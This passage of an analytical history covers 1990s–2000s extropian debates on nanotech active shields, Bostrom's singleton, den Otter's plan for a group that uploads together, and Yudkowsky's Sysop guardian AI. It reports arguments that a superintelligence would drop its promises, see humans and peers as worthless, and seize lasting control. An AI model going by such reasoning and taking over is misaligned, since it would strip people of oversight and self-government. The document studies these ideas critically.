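Drexler therefore wanted the democracies to stay far enough ahead to proceed carefully, while threatening their opponents as little as possible. They could buy time by releasing only limited assemblers, which make approved products, and by confining experiments with more capable ones to sealed laboratories. They could also destroy the records of how they built the first assemblers. He expected these measures to delay other developers but not stop them. He thought only "universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could hold them back indefinitely, and that such policing would be roughly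 as dangerous as what it prevented if anything like a modern government ran it.

### Active shields

The leading force would use the time it had gained to build active shields, automatic defenses that find and fight hostile replicators much as white blood cells fight bacteria. Drexler wanted engineers, hackers, hobbyists and automated design systems to compete inside sealed laboratories, some inventing threats and others defenses. He took the idea from Lenat's EURISKO program, which had evolved successful fleets for a naval war game. The builders would then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space.

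Drexler could not describe such a shield in detail, so he argued from analogy that one was possible. Immune systems hold off bacteria, police hold off criminals, and courts restrain other institutions. In each case the defenders know their territory, have reserves and can call on allies. He acknowledged that such defenses had often failed. Those failures matter more than he allowed, because a species survives when one animal's immune system fails, but if a shield protecting the whole planet failed, there would be no second planet where people could learn from the failure.

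Drexler also wrote that the shields would not have to withstand an attack by half a continent, because a leading force in doubt about an arms race would probably see to it that "no opponents are allowed to catch up". The shields would face only what attackers could gather in secret inside the protected territory. His defense thus works best after one group has made itself the only great military power.

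He tried to show that such a group could protect others without threatening them. His example was an automatic missile defense in space that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles and could not tell one side's missiles from the other's. No general would command it from day to day, and it would protect both sides as a sea or a mountain range had protected countries in earlier wars. Foreign experts could inspect the key parts to confirm its limits. The argument is persuasive for missiles because a mass launch is easy to recognize. Drexler's replicators would be much harder to sort, since the same assembler might build a medicine one day and a weapon the next. A shield against them would need wide discretion, and other countries would have less reason to see it as a neutral barrier.

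Drexler admitted that the world would face a "concentration of power greater than any in history". He wanted checks and balances, public scrutiny, a free press and the rule of law to restrain it. For technical disputes he proposed a "fact forum", in which each side would list what it considered the key facts and a referee would guide argument and cross-examination. He pointed out that democratic governments could already devastate continents and imprison their citizens, and that people tolerated this because those governments were fairly tame and stable. But those governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers, and Drexler himself had warned that advanced technology might end a state's need for workers and soldiers. Democracies' past restraint with such weapons is therefore limited evidence of how they would behave with assemblers.

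### One automatic police force or many private shields

Somebody has to own and direct a shield. Extropians discussed taking that control out of human hands altogether through automated policing, which they called nanarchy. Orion's Arm, a science-fiction world-building site, defines it as a system in which machines enforce certain policies and prevent anyone from overthrowing them, or from reprogramming them except through permitted channels.

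Nanarchy appealed to people who wanted security without a government, because it would leave no officials to abuse power. But someone would still have to write the policies and decide which channels to permit. Whoever did so would rule everyone else through that one decision, perhaps for as long as the machines lasted.

The other possibility was for people to defend themselves. In January 1997 Bostrom raised the dangers of nuclear weapons and nanotechnology on the Extropians list. Mark Grant, a contributor to *Extropy*, argued in reply that using force against a technology usually gives people a false sense of security, so they neglect realistic defenses (Grant 1997, *POLITICS: Re: Avoiding nuclear anarchy*). He asked which was safer, a world that had banned nanotechnology but where small groups of fanatics could still develop it, or one where "we all have numerous layers of active shields".

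Drexler would have agreed with the first half of this, since he too feared that threats would emerge in secret in a world that had done no open work on shields. But he wanted shields to defend whole territories, while Grant wanted everyone to have one. The meaning of the term had begun to shift. In 1999 another subscriber asked about Drexler's active shields. Robert Bradbury (1999), who had not read Drexler's book for some time, replied in *Re: Active Shield Concepts*. He described a soft fabric that turns as strong as steel when something sharp strikes it, and a swarm of tiny robots flying close to the wearer's body.

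Drexler thought defenders would be strong partly because they would know the ground and could mobilize the resources of a whole society, as an immune system mobilizes those of a whole body. A householder with a personal shield would know the ground but could not mobilize a society's resources. A shield worn as a suit also would not protect the air and crops around its wearer.

Some extropians imagined self-sufficient households using free, public-domain designs for everything, including defense. Hanson, in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed* (1996), replied that public designs might be much worse than private ones. People might also have to pay large taxes to keep their land, or fees to a provider of private law, and they would need advanced production to earn the money. A correspondent insisted that public-domain defenses should be far stronger than anything the remnant of a state could muster.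 Hanson answered that he had mentioned private defense systems. A household safe from a dying government could still have to pay whatever the strongest private agency asked.

By 2001 supporters of a single machine guardian, the Sysop, were arguing on the list that nothing else could prevent eventual disaster. Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, thought the nanarchy article in *Extropy* had already covered much of this debate. He argued that some threats are undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can establish whether they are dangerous. A guardian must either let such risks through or confine everyone to the few technologies it can check. He also expected the guardian to need about as much information as all of society handles. It would have to grow as society became more complex, until the entire system used most of its resources to monitor itself.

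These objections are strongest against a guardian that tries to foresee every danger or satisfy everybody's preferences. A system that watches for one kind of event, as Drexler's missile defense would, needs far less information. Guarding against replicators is again closer to the harder task of foreseeing every danger.

Sandberg preferred a society that keeps changing, in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. He conceded that this was messy and difficult to analyze. Such a society also needs every disaster to be survivable, but he argued that people were too quick to assume that certain technologies would be instantly and thoroughly devastating. The choice between one guardian and many shields depends largely on that assumption, because nobody can learn from a first attack that destroys everything. Neither side could measure how much damage a first attack would do, since there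 were no assemblers to study.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later looked for a middle course. Its 2020s book chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* accepts that cheap weapons might let a few people kill everyone, but warns against a world government strong enough to prevent it. Such a government would attract people who want to abuse its power, and if it destroyed itself, civilization might go with it. The chapter proposes many shields that watch one another as well as the public. Encrypted sensors would report only agreed signs of danger, as a dog trained to find bombs reports nothing else in a suitcase. If one shield attacked, the others would combine against it.

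Such an arrangement fails if one member gets too far ahead. Among ten equally strong shields, a rogue one faces nine times its own strength. If it becomes more than nine times as strong as each of the others, it can beat them all, even if they cooperate perfectly. The shields' owners would therefore have to share improvements quickly enough to keep any lead below that level. Setting up the shields is also dangerous, because each side may be tempted to strike for fear that the other will deploy first. The authors say they have no simple answer to this, and they admit they greatly fear that a shield "is itself a permanent military takeover".

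### Sandberg's test of a dominant technology

Sandberg doubted that anyone would get far enough ahead to carry out such a takeover. In his 1998 comment he set four conditions for a dominant technology. First, nothing else must be able to stop it, including simple measures such as hiding and infiltration. Second, its owner must be far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing a similar or competing technology. Third, the owner must be able to detect attempts to develop one. Fourth, the owner must be clearly willing to use it to dominate, even though desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

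He then applied the idea to nuclear weapons. The United States could not control their development worldwide. The nuclear powers later discouraged other countries from building them, but this did not make any country dominant. Sandberg did not check nuclear weapons against each of his conditions, but Drexler's remarks make it possible to do so for both bombs and assemblers.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Assemblers with automated design |
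|---|---|---|
| Nothing else can stop the technology | Not met: bombs cannot hold territory or defeat guerrillas | Possibly met, unless others have shields |
| The owner can prevent rivals | Not met: the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 | Met if conquest takes less time than catching up |
| The owner can detect rivals | Partly met: bombs require rare isotopes and large facilities | Hard to meet without watching almost everyone |
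| The owner is willing to risk retaliation | Not met: the United States did not use its early monopoly to conquer the world | More likely to be met if shields can stop the retaliation |

The row on detection is the most surprising, because assemblers would be a better instrument of conquest than bombs, but a leader would find it harder to know whether anyone else was building them. Drexler had used the hacker in the basement to show that a worldwide ban would fail, and the same hacker would threaten a leader's monopoly. To be sure of keeping its position, the leading force would need something like the totalitarian policing that he rejected. It might build the necessary sensors with its assemblers, but its control would then come from surveillance of everyone rather than from its original lead.

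It is difficult to judge in advance whether the owner of a dominant technology would use it to take control. In a 1945 Fortune poll cited by the Foresight Institute, almost a quarter of Americans agreed that the United States should have quickly used many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender. This opinion concerned an enemy in an existing war and does not show support for conquering the world, but it is a reason not to rely on public opinion as a restraint. In his 1998 comment on superintelligent machines, Nielsen suggested that very intelligent beings might have neither the wish nor the ability to dominate every part of other people's lives, and noted that the physicist Richard Feynman had never run for president. However, many different groups might gain the lead, and only one of them would need to be willing to take control.

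Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology were unlikely to meet his conditions because their development would involve earlier research, competing groups and prototypes. The atomic bomb's development involved all of these too, yet the United States was the only country to have the bomb for four years. Competition ensures that somebody will follow, but not that they will do so in time. Four years was too short for a country with a few slowly built bombs to take over the world, but a week might be long enough for a country with replicators if Drexler was right about them.

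Participants also disagreed about how large a group would need to be to take over. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) observed that people usually feared a takeover by a small laboratory. He found this hard to take seriously, although others on the list plainly did. A correspondent replied that a sudden takeover would probably require at least a small country or a major corporation, and more likely a large country. This makes it easier to guess who might try, since large countries' intelligence services already watch one another, but the result would be no less dangerous for the rest of the world.

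Sandberg's test requires almost unlimited power, so a group could fail it and still hold a great deal of control. For instance, the group might let rivals develop medicines and computers and stop only those whose work threatened its own security. Bostrom wanted a word that would cover such cases as well.

### A power without rivals

In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power "which does not face any external competition" and is limited only by nature and the standards it sets for itself. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent one would form before very long. Yudkowsky had just associated the idea with a world free of competition, and Bostrom corrected him by explaining that a singleton could choose to keep an internal "tooth-and-claw" struggle going.

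Two months later Bostrom (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, was still looking for a good definition. He wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones, and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with having a single mind. He left the singleton's goal open, but one possibility was to let humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion. He thought people should study such possibilities because their choices before the Singularity might determine which of them came about. Yudkowsky, he wrote, believed that what followed the Singularity could take care of itself.

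Bostrom took his example of inefficiency from Hanson's paper of that year, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Hanson modeled a Darwinian race to colonize space, in which settlers who travel and reproduce fastest claim the next star systems and leave the most descendants at the frontier. For example, two groups might hold 100 units of fuel and material between them and both want the same empty star system. If they travel slowly, each burns 5 units and 90 are left. But either can arrive first by burning a little more than the other, so both keep raising their speed. When each burns 40, they still arrive together, but only 20 units are left. A group that refuses to race keeps its fuel but loses the star system, and after many such contests only racers remain at the frontier.

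Neither group can stop this by acting sensibly on its own. They could sign a treaty, but it would be hard to enforce across interstellar distances. A singleton could limit everyone's speed before the ships left. Hanson's model is thus the strongest argument Bostrom had for a single authority, since it does not assume that anyone is wicked or foolish. It does assume free competition at the frontier and a very long time for selection to work. It gives little reason to rush to create a singleton on Earth unless the settlers are about to leave.

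### "Noncoercive world government"

On November 29, 1998, Peter McCluskey replied that "noncoercive world government" would be an appropriate name for what Bostrom had described. He added that the two halves of the phrase sound odd together, which probably reflected the difficulty of satisfying all of Bostrom's desires.

Bostrom answered the same day that people can be free from coercion without having all their desires satisfied. He seems to have taken McCluskey to mean the desires of people living under the singleton, though McCluskey's remark reads more naturally as saying that Bostrom wanted incompatible things from it. Bostrom also addressed the main objection with an example. If people lived as uploads, the singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or steal from one another. It could also prevent any group from using force to stop others from joining communities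 of their choice.

This is a good reply by the extropians' own standard. Max More allowed force only against those who violate other people's persons or property, and in Bostrom's world nobody could commit such a violation, so nobody would have to use force in return. But the singleton runs the computers, so it decides what counts as property and who owns what at the start. The uploads cannot injure each other, but they cannot resist the singleton either, and by Bostrom's definition only its self-imposed standards prevent it from changing the rules and coercing them.

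On December 8 Hanson suggested that Bostrom was talking about what economists call Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The world would then have no "market and government failures", and an observer could describe it as a system optimizing something rather than as a set of agents in conflict.

Hanson's translation made the idea more precise, but it also showed that an efficient outcome need not be free or fair. In the example of the two colonizing groups, the race leaves each group 10 units, while a singleton that prevents the race saves 90. If it gives each group 45, both are better off than in the race. If it gives one group 89 and the other 1, the poorer group is worse off than in the race, but the outcome is still Pareto optimal because that group can gain only at the richer group's expense. An outcome in which a dictator owned everything would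 also be Pareto optimal. Whether a singleton would improve on competition therefore depends on how it divides what it saves.

Hanson's version also has no ruler, since a world of many independent parties could be Pareto optimal if bargains and contracts worked perfectly. Most extropians would have liked such a world, but it is hard to see how its bargains could bind a party strong enough to break them.

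### Does the remedy repeat the danger?

Bostrom returned to the idea in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), this time arguing that unrestrained competition among future minds might gradually eliminate what humans value. He saw no firm reason for the common assumption that evolution tends toward better forms of life. Suppose that minds that never play, rest or enjoy anything do slightly more work, and can therefore make slightly more copies of themselves. After enough generations they would make up nearly the whole population. A singleton could prevent this by changing the population's "fitness function", the relation between a being's traits and its success in reproducing. It might, for example, tax copying by minds of that kind. A society with competitors could not do this alone, because it would lose ground to any society that did not impose the tax.

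In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), published in a journal the following year, Bostrom gave the definition he had been looking for in 1998. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation. The mention of taxation made McCluskey's word "government" more apt than it had been in 1998.

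His examples of a singleton included a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an upload that had made itself superintelligent and taken over. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A moral code might qualify. If its followers gave one another preferential treatment, others would have reason to adopt it, and it could spread until everybody obeyed and enforced it. This kind of singleton looks much like the spontaneous order that extropians admired.

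Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he pointed to the long growth of political units from bands of hunters to nation states and international organizations. But his definition is so broad that either a shared morality or a tyrant would fulfill the forecast, so it tells people very little about what to fear. He chose the broad term because all these arrangements could solve problems of global coordination.

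He listed four such problems: arms races, the race to colonize space, the evolution of undesirable kinds of life, and extreme inequality. His example of extreme inequality was a state, elite or individual that gains a decisive lead in superintelligence or nanotechnology and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. Bostrom added in parentheses that such a group might itself form a singleton, but that one created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. Later in the paper he described a decisive technological lead as a plausible way for a singleton to arise, and cited Drexler.

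So it matters a great deal when a singleton forms. Suppose two equally matched groups compete for a prize of 100, and the contest destroys 40, leaving 60 for the winner. Each has an even chance and can expect 30, so both gain by agreeing in advance to take 50 each. If one group learns that its chance of winning is 90 percent, it can expect 54 from the contest and will refuse an equal split. It might still accept 70, which leaves the other group 30 instead of an expected 6. A bargain remains possible because fighting would destroy part of the prize. If the leader can win without destroying anything, as a group with Drexler's assemblers might, it can take the whole 100 and has no selfish reason to share it.

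That supports Bostrom's preference for acting early, while nobody knows who will win. But an early agreement would be hard to enforce, because the parties would lack the means to detect and stop a cheat, as Drexler argued about a worldwide ban. Once the breakthrough gives one party those means, it no longer needs the agreement. Bostrom expected better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, to make a singleton easier to form, and these tools might arrive early enough to police a treaty. He also thought widespread cryptography could make singletons that rely on centralized control harder to form.

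Even a fair agreement would leave the new authority stronger than everyone who signed it. Drexler wanted the leading force to build institutions with "great built-in inertia" in their objectives, so that opponents could have some confidence in its promises. That inertia would help keep a good agreement in force, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes. A power able to prevent every internal threat to its supremacy might treat attempts to correct those mistakes as threats.

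Bostrom acknowledged this cost. If a state ruins its economy today, other states may overtake it or intervene, and its people may emigrate or look at richer neighbors and demand reform. None of this would work under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbors. A good singleton might reduce the risk by maintaining different societies within itself, but it could also close them. He thought that with surveillance, mind control and other security technologies, a singleton might remain stable forever. The danger that the extropians debated would then be permanent if the wrong group formed the singleton, and a well-meaning group would have only one chance to get its design right.

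## Racing to be first: den Otter's plan for a group that uploads together

Bostrom hoped people would agree on how to share power before anyone had a decisive lead. A regular on the Extropians list who posted as den Otter assumed that somebody would win, and he wanted to be one of the winners. He argued for this unusually frankly between 1998 and 2000, mostly against Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. One supporter, Paul Hughes, complained in *IA vs. AI was* (1999) that people who preferred enhancing humans to building AI seemed to be a minority on the list.

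### Wait, and get rich

Den Otter's first premise was that whoever "transcends" first, the list's word for becoming a superintelligence, controls what follows. In March 1999 he wrote that any such Power other than yourself is an unacceptable threat, because no human can predict it and everyone is at its mercy. He applied this to uploaded people as well as machines. Even the kindest person might become a genocidal Power after uploading, and though a cruel one might become kind, he would not bet his life on it. He preferred no Singularity to one that left him in the hands of "posthuman Gods". He concluded that a rational person would delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he himself could transcend.

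Den Otter could not do this alone, so in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he proposed a "Singularity Club", in the same month as the list's debate on Vinge. He reasoned that only a handful of people understood what was coming, and that most of them were transhumanists, many with scientific or technical talent. He thought they should follow the relevant technologies, acquire wealth by any effective means and set up a research facility to turn themselves into superintelligences through gradual enhancement and uploading. Members would watch one another closely and all upload at the same time, after which "all bets are off". He accepted that the most likely outcome was failure and death, but he thought he had nothing to lose, which was also why he had signed up to have his body frozen.

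Yudkowsky answered that the group had neither money nor power. The nanotechnology company Zyvex or the laboratories at MIT might have an edge, he said, but if all the extropians worked together they would slow things down. Enhancing human brains would take at least a decade, because the treatment would have to start in infancy to be really effective. He also trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs. He thought the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one.

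Den Otter conceded the point about money and called it a major flaw. By the following March, he was calling the accumulation of wealth arguably the most useful thing any transhumanist organization could do. He suspected that uploading would never become an ordinary product, because one or several laboratories would build expensive prototypes and the Singularity would follow before the price could fall. If he was right, Sandberg's evidence about mobile phones was not reassuring, because adoption would stop at the first few buyers.

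### Lorrey's proposal to vet the candidates

Mike Lorrey, another list member, thought the policy of waiting for one's own turn was self-defeating. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Lorrey (1999) argued that if everyone guards against even one other person getting there first, nobody will ever upload, because someone has to be first. Test subjects would go first, followed by people who could afford to upload, who would help to bring in everyone else. Lorrey therefore wanted to keep unethical people out of the first group. Candidates would answer questions about integrity and verbal contracts while lie detectors and voice-stress analyzers checked their answers. They would then take something like an oath of office, because Lorrey considered "god" an office too.

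Den Otter replied that this would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people. Someone with enough money or intelligence could trick the machines or bribe the investigators, and the rich and powerful had no reason to submit to the test. The test also couldn't show how a person's character would change after uploading.

Lee Daniel Crocker, a list member known for respecting other people's goals, supported this last objection. Yudkowsky had written that a large organization would choose someone like Crocker, but Crocker answered that he would not trust himself. He said he was an altruist because he could not get what he wanted without other people's cooperation, and that if that changed, his attitude would probably change too.

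In response, Lorrey added a safeguard. The first uploads would accept hard-wired restrictions, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, until perhaps 10,000 people had uploaded and could check any one of them. This deals with Crocker's problem better than an interview could, because it tries to keep each upload dependent on others. But the restrictions would have to hold while the uploads became more capable than the people who had designed them. Yudkowsky doubted that promises would last even that long. He argued that humans keep their word on principle because they are fallible and can hurt one another, and that a superintelligence would see that these reasons no longer applied to it.

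### What is it worth to be first?

A simple formula, which none of the participants used, shows where they disagreed. Let p be your chance of being first, w your chance of a good future if you are, and v your chance of one if someone or something else is first. Your overall prospects are then

U = pw + (1 − p)v

The table shows U when w is 0.5. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Prospects if someone else is first (v) | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
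|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.3002 | 0.302 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.6998 | 0.698 | 0.68 |

Den Otter put v near zero, as in the top row, where a tenfold increase in your chance of being first makes your prospects ten times better and nothing else you can do matters. Yudkowsky put v equal to w, so p drops out. He wrote in March 1999 that the chance that some humans transcend with their selves intact while others die is effectively zero, so there are "no differential choices between humans". He reasoned that anyone whose self survived would not kill off their fellow humans.

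Den Otter was himself a counterexample, since a year later he described erasing the rest of humanity as "optional" and added that if it was the most logical course, all ascending minds would take it. In September 1999 Yudkowsky made a better argument. If an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motives through the change, the same method could produce a reliably benevolent Power. If motives cannot survive, being the one who starts does not help den Otter. On either assumption, w and v rise or fall together.

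This narrows the gap between w and v without closing it. A method that can preserve a selfish motive can also preserve a kind one, but whoever is first may not use it that way. Den Otter also wanted to feel "the glory of ascension *personally*", which even a benevolent stranger's success could not give him. For that, his own stream of consciousness had to continue, even if his character changed beyond recognition.

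The formula also shows that his policy neglects the benefit of raising v. If p is 0.01, w is 0.5 and v is zero, raising v to 0.05 adds about 0.05 to your prospects. To gain as much by racing, you would have to raise your chance of being first from 1 percent to about 11 percent. Most people's chance of being first is tiny, so they would do better to improve the behavior of whoever wins, even with a method as unreliable as Lorrey's vetting. Den Otter could reject this conclusion only by arguing that nobody can raise v at all.

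The formula leaves out the risk of a catastrophe during the delay. If s is the chance that civilization survives until the Singularity, U becomes s[pw + (1 − p)v]. Someone who puts v at zero should accept a delay that raises p from 0.001 to 0.01 even if it cuts s from 90 percent to 10 percent. For someone who puts v equal to w, the delay only adds danger.

Den Otter thought the danger was much smaller. In August 1999 he argued that nuclear weapons had existed for more than fifty years without a nuclear war, and that most people would probably survive one, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everyone. He said people could escape a nanotechnology war by moving into space, and in March he had suggested Mars. Yudkowsky asked why he should help build a Mars colony if only den Otter was going to transcend. He also thought the nuclear precedent was misleading, because a nuclear arsenal takes years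 to build and rivals can see it being built, while one person in a laboratory with self-copying machines could have a complete arsenal within hours.

If everyone reasoned as den Otter did, they would all try to stop one another. Yudkowsky called this a "snake-pit" and put any one person's chance of winning it at no more than one in a hundred. In July 1999, den Otter wrote, with a winking face, that it would not be hard to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would do it, but compared this to trying to steer a car by shooting out its tires. He wrote that killing him would gain only a few years and would also end his work on human intelligence enhancement, a technology den Otter wanted.

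### Is the second wave safer?

In the bottom row of the table, being first is a disadvantage. Yudkowsky argued in July 1999 that if the first uploads are charitable, it is much safer to be in the second wave, because the first people to try the procedure will be more like "suicide volunteers". He expected that a rough scan that destroys the brain would probably come before a perfect one that leaves it intact.

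Den Otter's first technical answer was to test the procedure on animals, and then on people who did not grasp the full potential of being uploaded. He suggested that keen computer gamers might line up for it if the experimenters promised them the ultimate game. His second answer was to upload gradually, without a scan. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer from gradually replacing the brain's parts. Den Otter thought a scan would produce only a copy, which was useless to the person copied. Yudkowsky noted that refusing to use a scan left him without a backup.

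Animal tests would also be of little help with the more dangerous step of upgrading an uploaded mind to superintelligence. Den Otter proposed that each upload test changes on slow copies of itself and adopt the changes that worked. This is a sensible way to catch gross failures, but a copy that runs slowly for a short time may not reveal a change of character that takes years to develop. Den Otter himself argued against trusting anyone else on the grounds that minds change unpredictably as they grow.

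His main reply was that the first wave would not be charitable, because a superintelligence would find humans incredibly slow and would have no rational reason to create competitors by helping them. Max More disagreed in the thread, writing that by the same reasoning adults should keep children ignorant. He would welcome a rich and educated Africa because it would add hugely to the world's ideas and goods, and he thought a superintelligence should likewise see new uploads as partners for exchange. He said he would not want total control even for himself.

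Den Otter answered that cooperation was "something for the weak and limited" and that a mind able to redesign itself would never need partners. It could build more computing modules when it met an obstacle, and it could remove its own desire for company. He concluded that peers would have negative value, because they would offer nothing and might use up resources or attack.

More's examples involve people who can do things for one another that neither could do as efficiently alone. Den Otter described a mind for which this was no longer true, so the two were partly talking about different stages of development. More's argument is stronger for an early superintelligence that still depends on human factories and power stations. Like den Otter, More preferred enhancing humans to building independent AIs, and he thought it sensible to deal with potentially hostile superintelligences from a position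 of strength.

### One AI or a thousand uploads

Yudkowsky and den Otter repeatedly argued over whether uploading or AI was the better bet for a purely selfish person. In July 1999 Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being among the first six uploads at 1 percent, which he called extremely optimistic. He put the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10 percent, which he called extremely pessimistic. By those figures, AI was ten times the better bet. Den Otter asked why there should be only six uploads, since 600 or 6,000 would suit him as well. He also disliked the idea of a machine that killed its user nine times out of ten. He estimated that his plan gave everyone a better than 10 percent chance of survival, and members of the group up to 50 percent. He thought altruistic uploads would protect the people left behind, and selfish ones would probably not risk a deadly fight over it.

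They also disagreed about which technology would come first. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, with the average person able to upload twenty years later. On that timetable, a club that waited for uploading would have to hold back both war and AI for decades. Den Otter pointed out that Yudkowsky allowed 25 years between assemblers and uploading, despite having said that nearly everything Drexler described would follow within a year of the first assembler. Den Otter thought nanotechnology that powerful might make uploading possible by 2020. Yudkowsky also objected to the general idea, arguing that no human could become a Power without serious damage unless another Power was there to help. Neither man had much evidence, and the assemblers on which den Otter's date depended did not arrive.

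In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the debate on March 12 by suggesting that an AI could do anything for the group that a human upload could. He wanted the AI to be a Sysop, a guardian that would let everyone upload and stop them from harming one another. Den Otter would accept a Sysop only as a last resort. He proposed instead that a "dumb" computer upload the members, either into separate capsules that would shoot off into space or into one shared system where they might fight or merge.

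Yudkowsky then argued that the group's members would fight each other until one was left if attack was easier than defense, even if the group had beaten every rival, so that p was 1. In a group of a thousand, each member's chance of being the survivor is at most 0.1 percent by symmetry. A larger group therefore raises p only by lowering w. Den Otter replied that 0.1 percent control was better than none, which is true only if v is zero.

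Den Otter's better reply was that the group's members need not fight. If each could destroy the others, all would be safer with a bargain, as the nuclear powers had been. He thought this gave uploads about the same odds that Yudkowsky gave the Sysop, 10 to 70 percent, and he would rather face a thousand peers than one vastly superior Power. Yudkowsky granted that such a balance might be physically possible, and gave it a 20 to 40 percent chance of being stable, but he did not believe the group could reach it. Even if it could, with a 30 percent chance of stability the group would need a one-in-three chance of beating everyone else to match 10 percent, his lowest estimate for AI.

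That lowest estimate is open to challenge, however. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up an earlier figure of 30 percent, but he defended the range. He argued that putting the chance of success with AI below 10 percent would require definite knowledge that nobody had. But not knowing the odds does not mean they are at least one in ten. He also did not give uploading the same benefit of the doubt, since he counted every condition that plan had to meet and let its odds fall below one in a thousand.

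Yudkowsky also compared the prizes. He gave a person a 10 to 70 percent chance of getting 10<sup>47</sup> particles to compute with through AI, and between one chance in a billion and one in a thousand of getting 10<sup>56</sup> through uploading. Counted in particles, uploading is better across the whole range, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10<sup>56</sup> averages 10<sup>47</sup>, more than AI offers at 70 percent. His case for AI therefore depends on his claim that a thousand times as much mass does not bring a thousand times as much fun. Den Otter doubted that a human could know this. But when Yudkowsky asked whether he would prefer a certain one six-billionth of the solar system or a one-in-six-billion chance of it all, den Otter chose the certain share. He objected only that the odds were unrealistic, saying that his real rivals were a small financial and technological elite.

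### What would stop a member from starting early?

Den Otter's plan required people who didn't trust anyone to trust one another until they uploaded. He saw this problem and called for a good security system to prevent anyone from "ascending on the sly". But whoever ran that system would have the best opportunity to cheat. Den Otter had asked who would monitor the Sysop, and he had no answer to the same question about his own group.

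A very small head start could be decisive. If uploads think a million times faster than people, a member who starts one minute early has the equivalent of almost two years to prepare before the others begin. Even a perfectly simultaneous start might not help. Yudkowsky argued in March 2000 that upgrading is a runaway process and so cannot stay synchronized. The first member able to rewrite its own source code would become the only Power.

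Whether he was right depends on how the members' capabilities grow. Suppose one member begins 1 percent ahead of another and neither copies the other. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the gap is still 1 percent after each has become a thousand times more capable. If growth feeds on itself, so that doubling a mind's capability quadruples its speed of improvement, the leader is twice as capable as the other once it has grown a hundredfold, and eleven times as capable once it has grown a thousandfold. The club could therefore stay together in a gentle takeoff, when coming first matters least, but would probably break up in the kind of explosion den Otter feared.

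Den Otter suggested that AIs without consciousness might keep the members evenly matched for a while, but admitted that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". In his view, anyone who let the others cheat them would have only themselves to blame. His theory of rational behavior makes cheating likely, because if peers have negative value to a superintelligence, each member should want to be the only one, and each knows the others have reasoned the same way.

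Yudkowsky supplied what may be the best restraint on cheating, which is that nobody wants to upload before the others while the first upload is likely to die or go mad. But the tests that make the procedure safe for the group also make it safe for a cheat, so this restraint would disappear just as the group was ready to begin.

People outside the club would have even less protection. Den Otter said that some members might choose to uplift the rest of humanity later, but the plan did not require it. He insisted that he excluded no one and that people excluded themselves through indifference or defeatism. The group could in theory be almost any size, but he also told people to be sure to get rich. He wanted uninformed volunteers for the early experiments, so a recruit would have had good reason to ask whether he was joining as a member or a test subject.

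Yudkowsky thought few people would help a project that might conquer the world and crush them. He predicted that if den Otter became rich enough to proceed without their help, someone would get scared and "nuke his laboratories". By den Otter's own rule that person would be acting rationally, because to outsiders the club was a Power other than themselves. Den Otter expected a dedicated group to get around any government ban. He did not try to hide the plan, which he said was "all over the web".

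## Giving control to a machine guardian: Yudkowsky's Sysop and its critics

Den Otter and Mike Lorrey disagreed about who should reach the Singularity first, but both expected people to hold the power. Yudkowsky wanted to give that power to a machine that would have no personal use for it. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer and decides what each account may do. Through 2000 and 2001 he defended the idea against other transhumanists, many of whom found it sinister or unworkable.

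### Two requests to the Sysop

Yudkowsky and den Otter agreed that nobody can force a sufficiently advanced mind to do anything, even by writing its source code. Yudkowsky reasoned that if all such minds arrive at the same ultimate goals, humans can do nothing about the result. If they don't, programmers might build a mind with "momentum", which carries out its original instructions because it has nothing better to do. The Sysop's instructions would be to offer everyone the chance to upload and upgrade, and to let nobody harm anybody else. It would have to stay more intelligent than any of the people it protected.

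Everyone would act on the physical world only through the Sysop's application programming interface (API), the set of commands by which one program requests an action from another. A word processor, for example, saves a file by sending a request to the operating system instead of writing to the disk directly. The operating system rejects the request if the file belongs to another user.

Suppose an uploaded woman owns an asteroid and wants to turn part of it into a telescope mirror. She gives the command as if she controlled the atoms directly. The Sysop checks whether the change would harm anyone without their consent, finds that it would not, and makes the mirror. She need not notice the Sysop. If she then tries to turn the mirror into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house, the Sysop refuses and she gets an "illegal operation" error. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the laser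 example to argue that an all-powerful guardian need not be meddlesome.

The Sysop would have to decide who owned what before it could protect anyone's property. Yudkowsky imagined it offering each living person, rich or poor, a choice between staying on Old Earth and uploading with a six-billionth of the solar system. He saw that a person who made a million copies of themselves could then claim a million more shares, and that such copying might leave people in poverty. He proposed dividing the matter only once and requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give it enough to live on. These may be good rules, but they go well beyond stopping violence, because enforcing them would mean carrying out the largest distribution of property in history.

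### Why nobody would need to win

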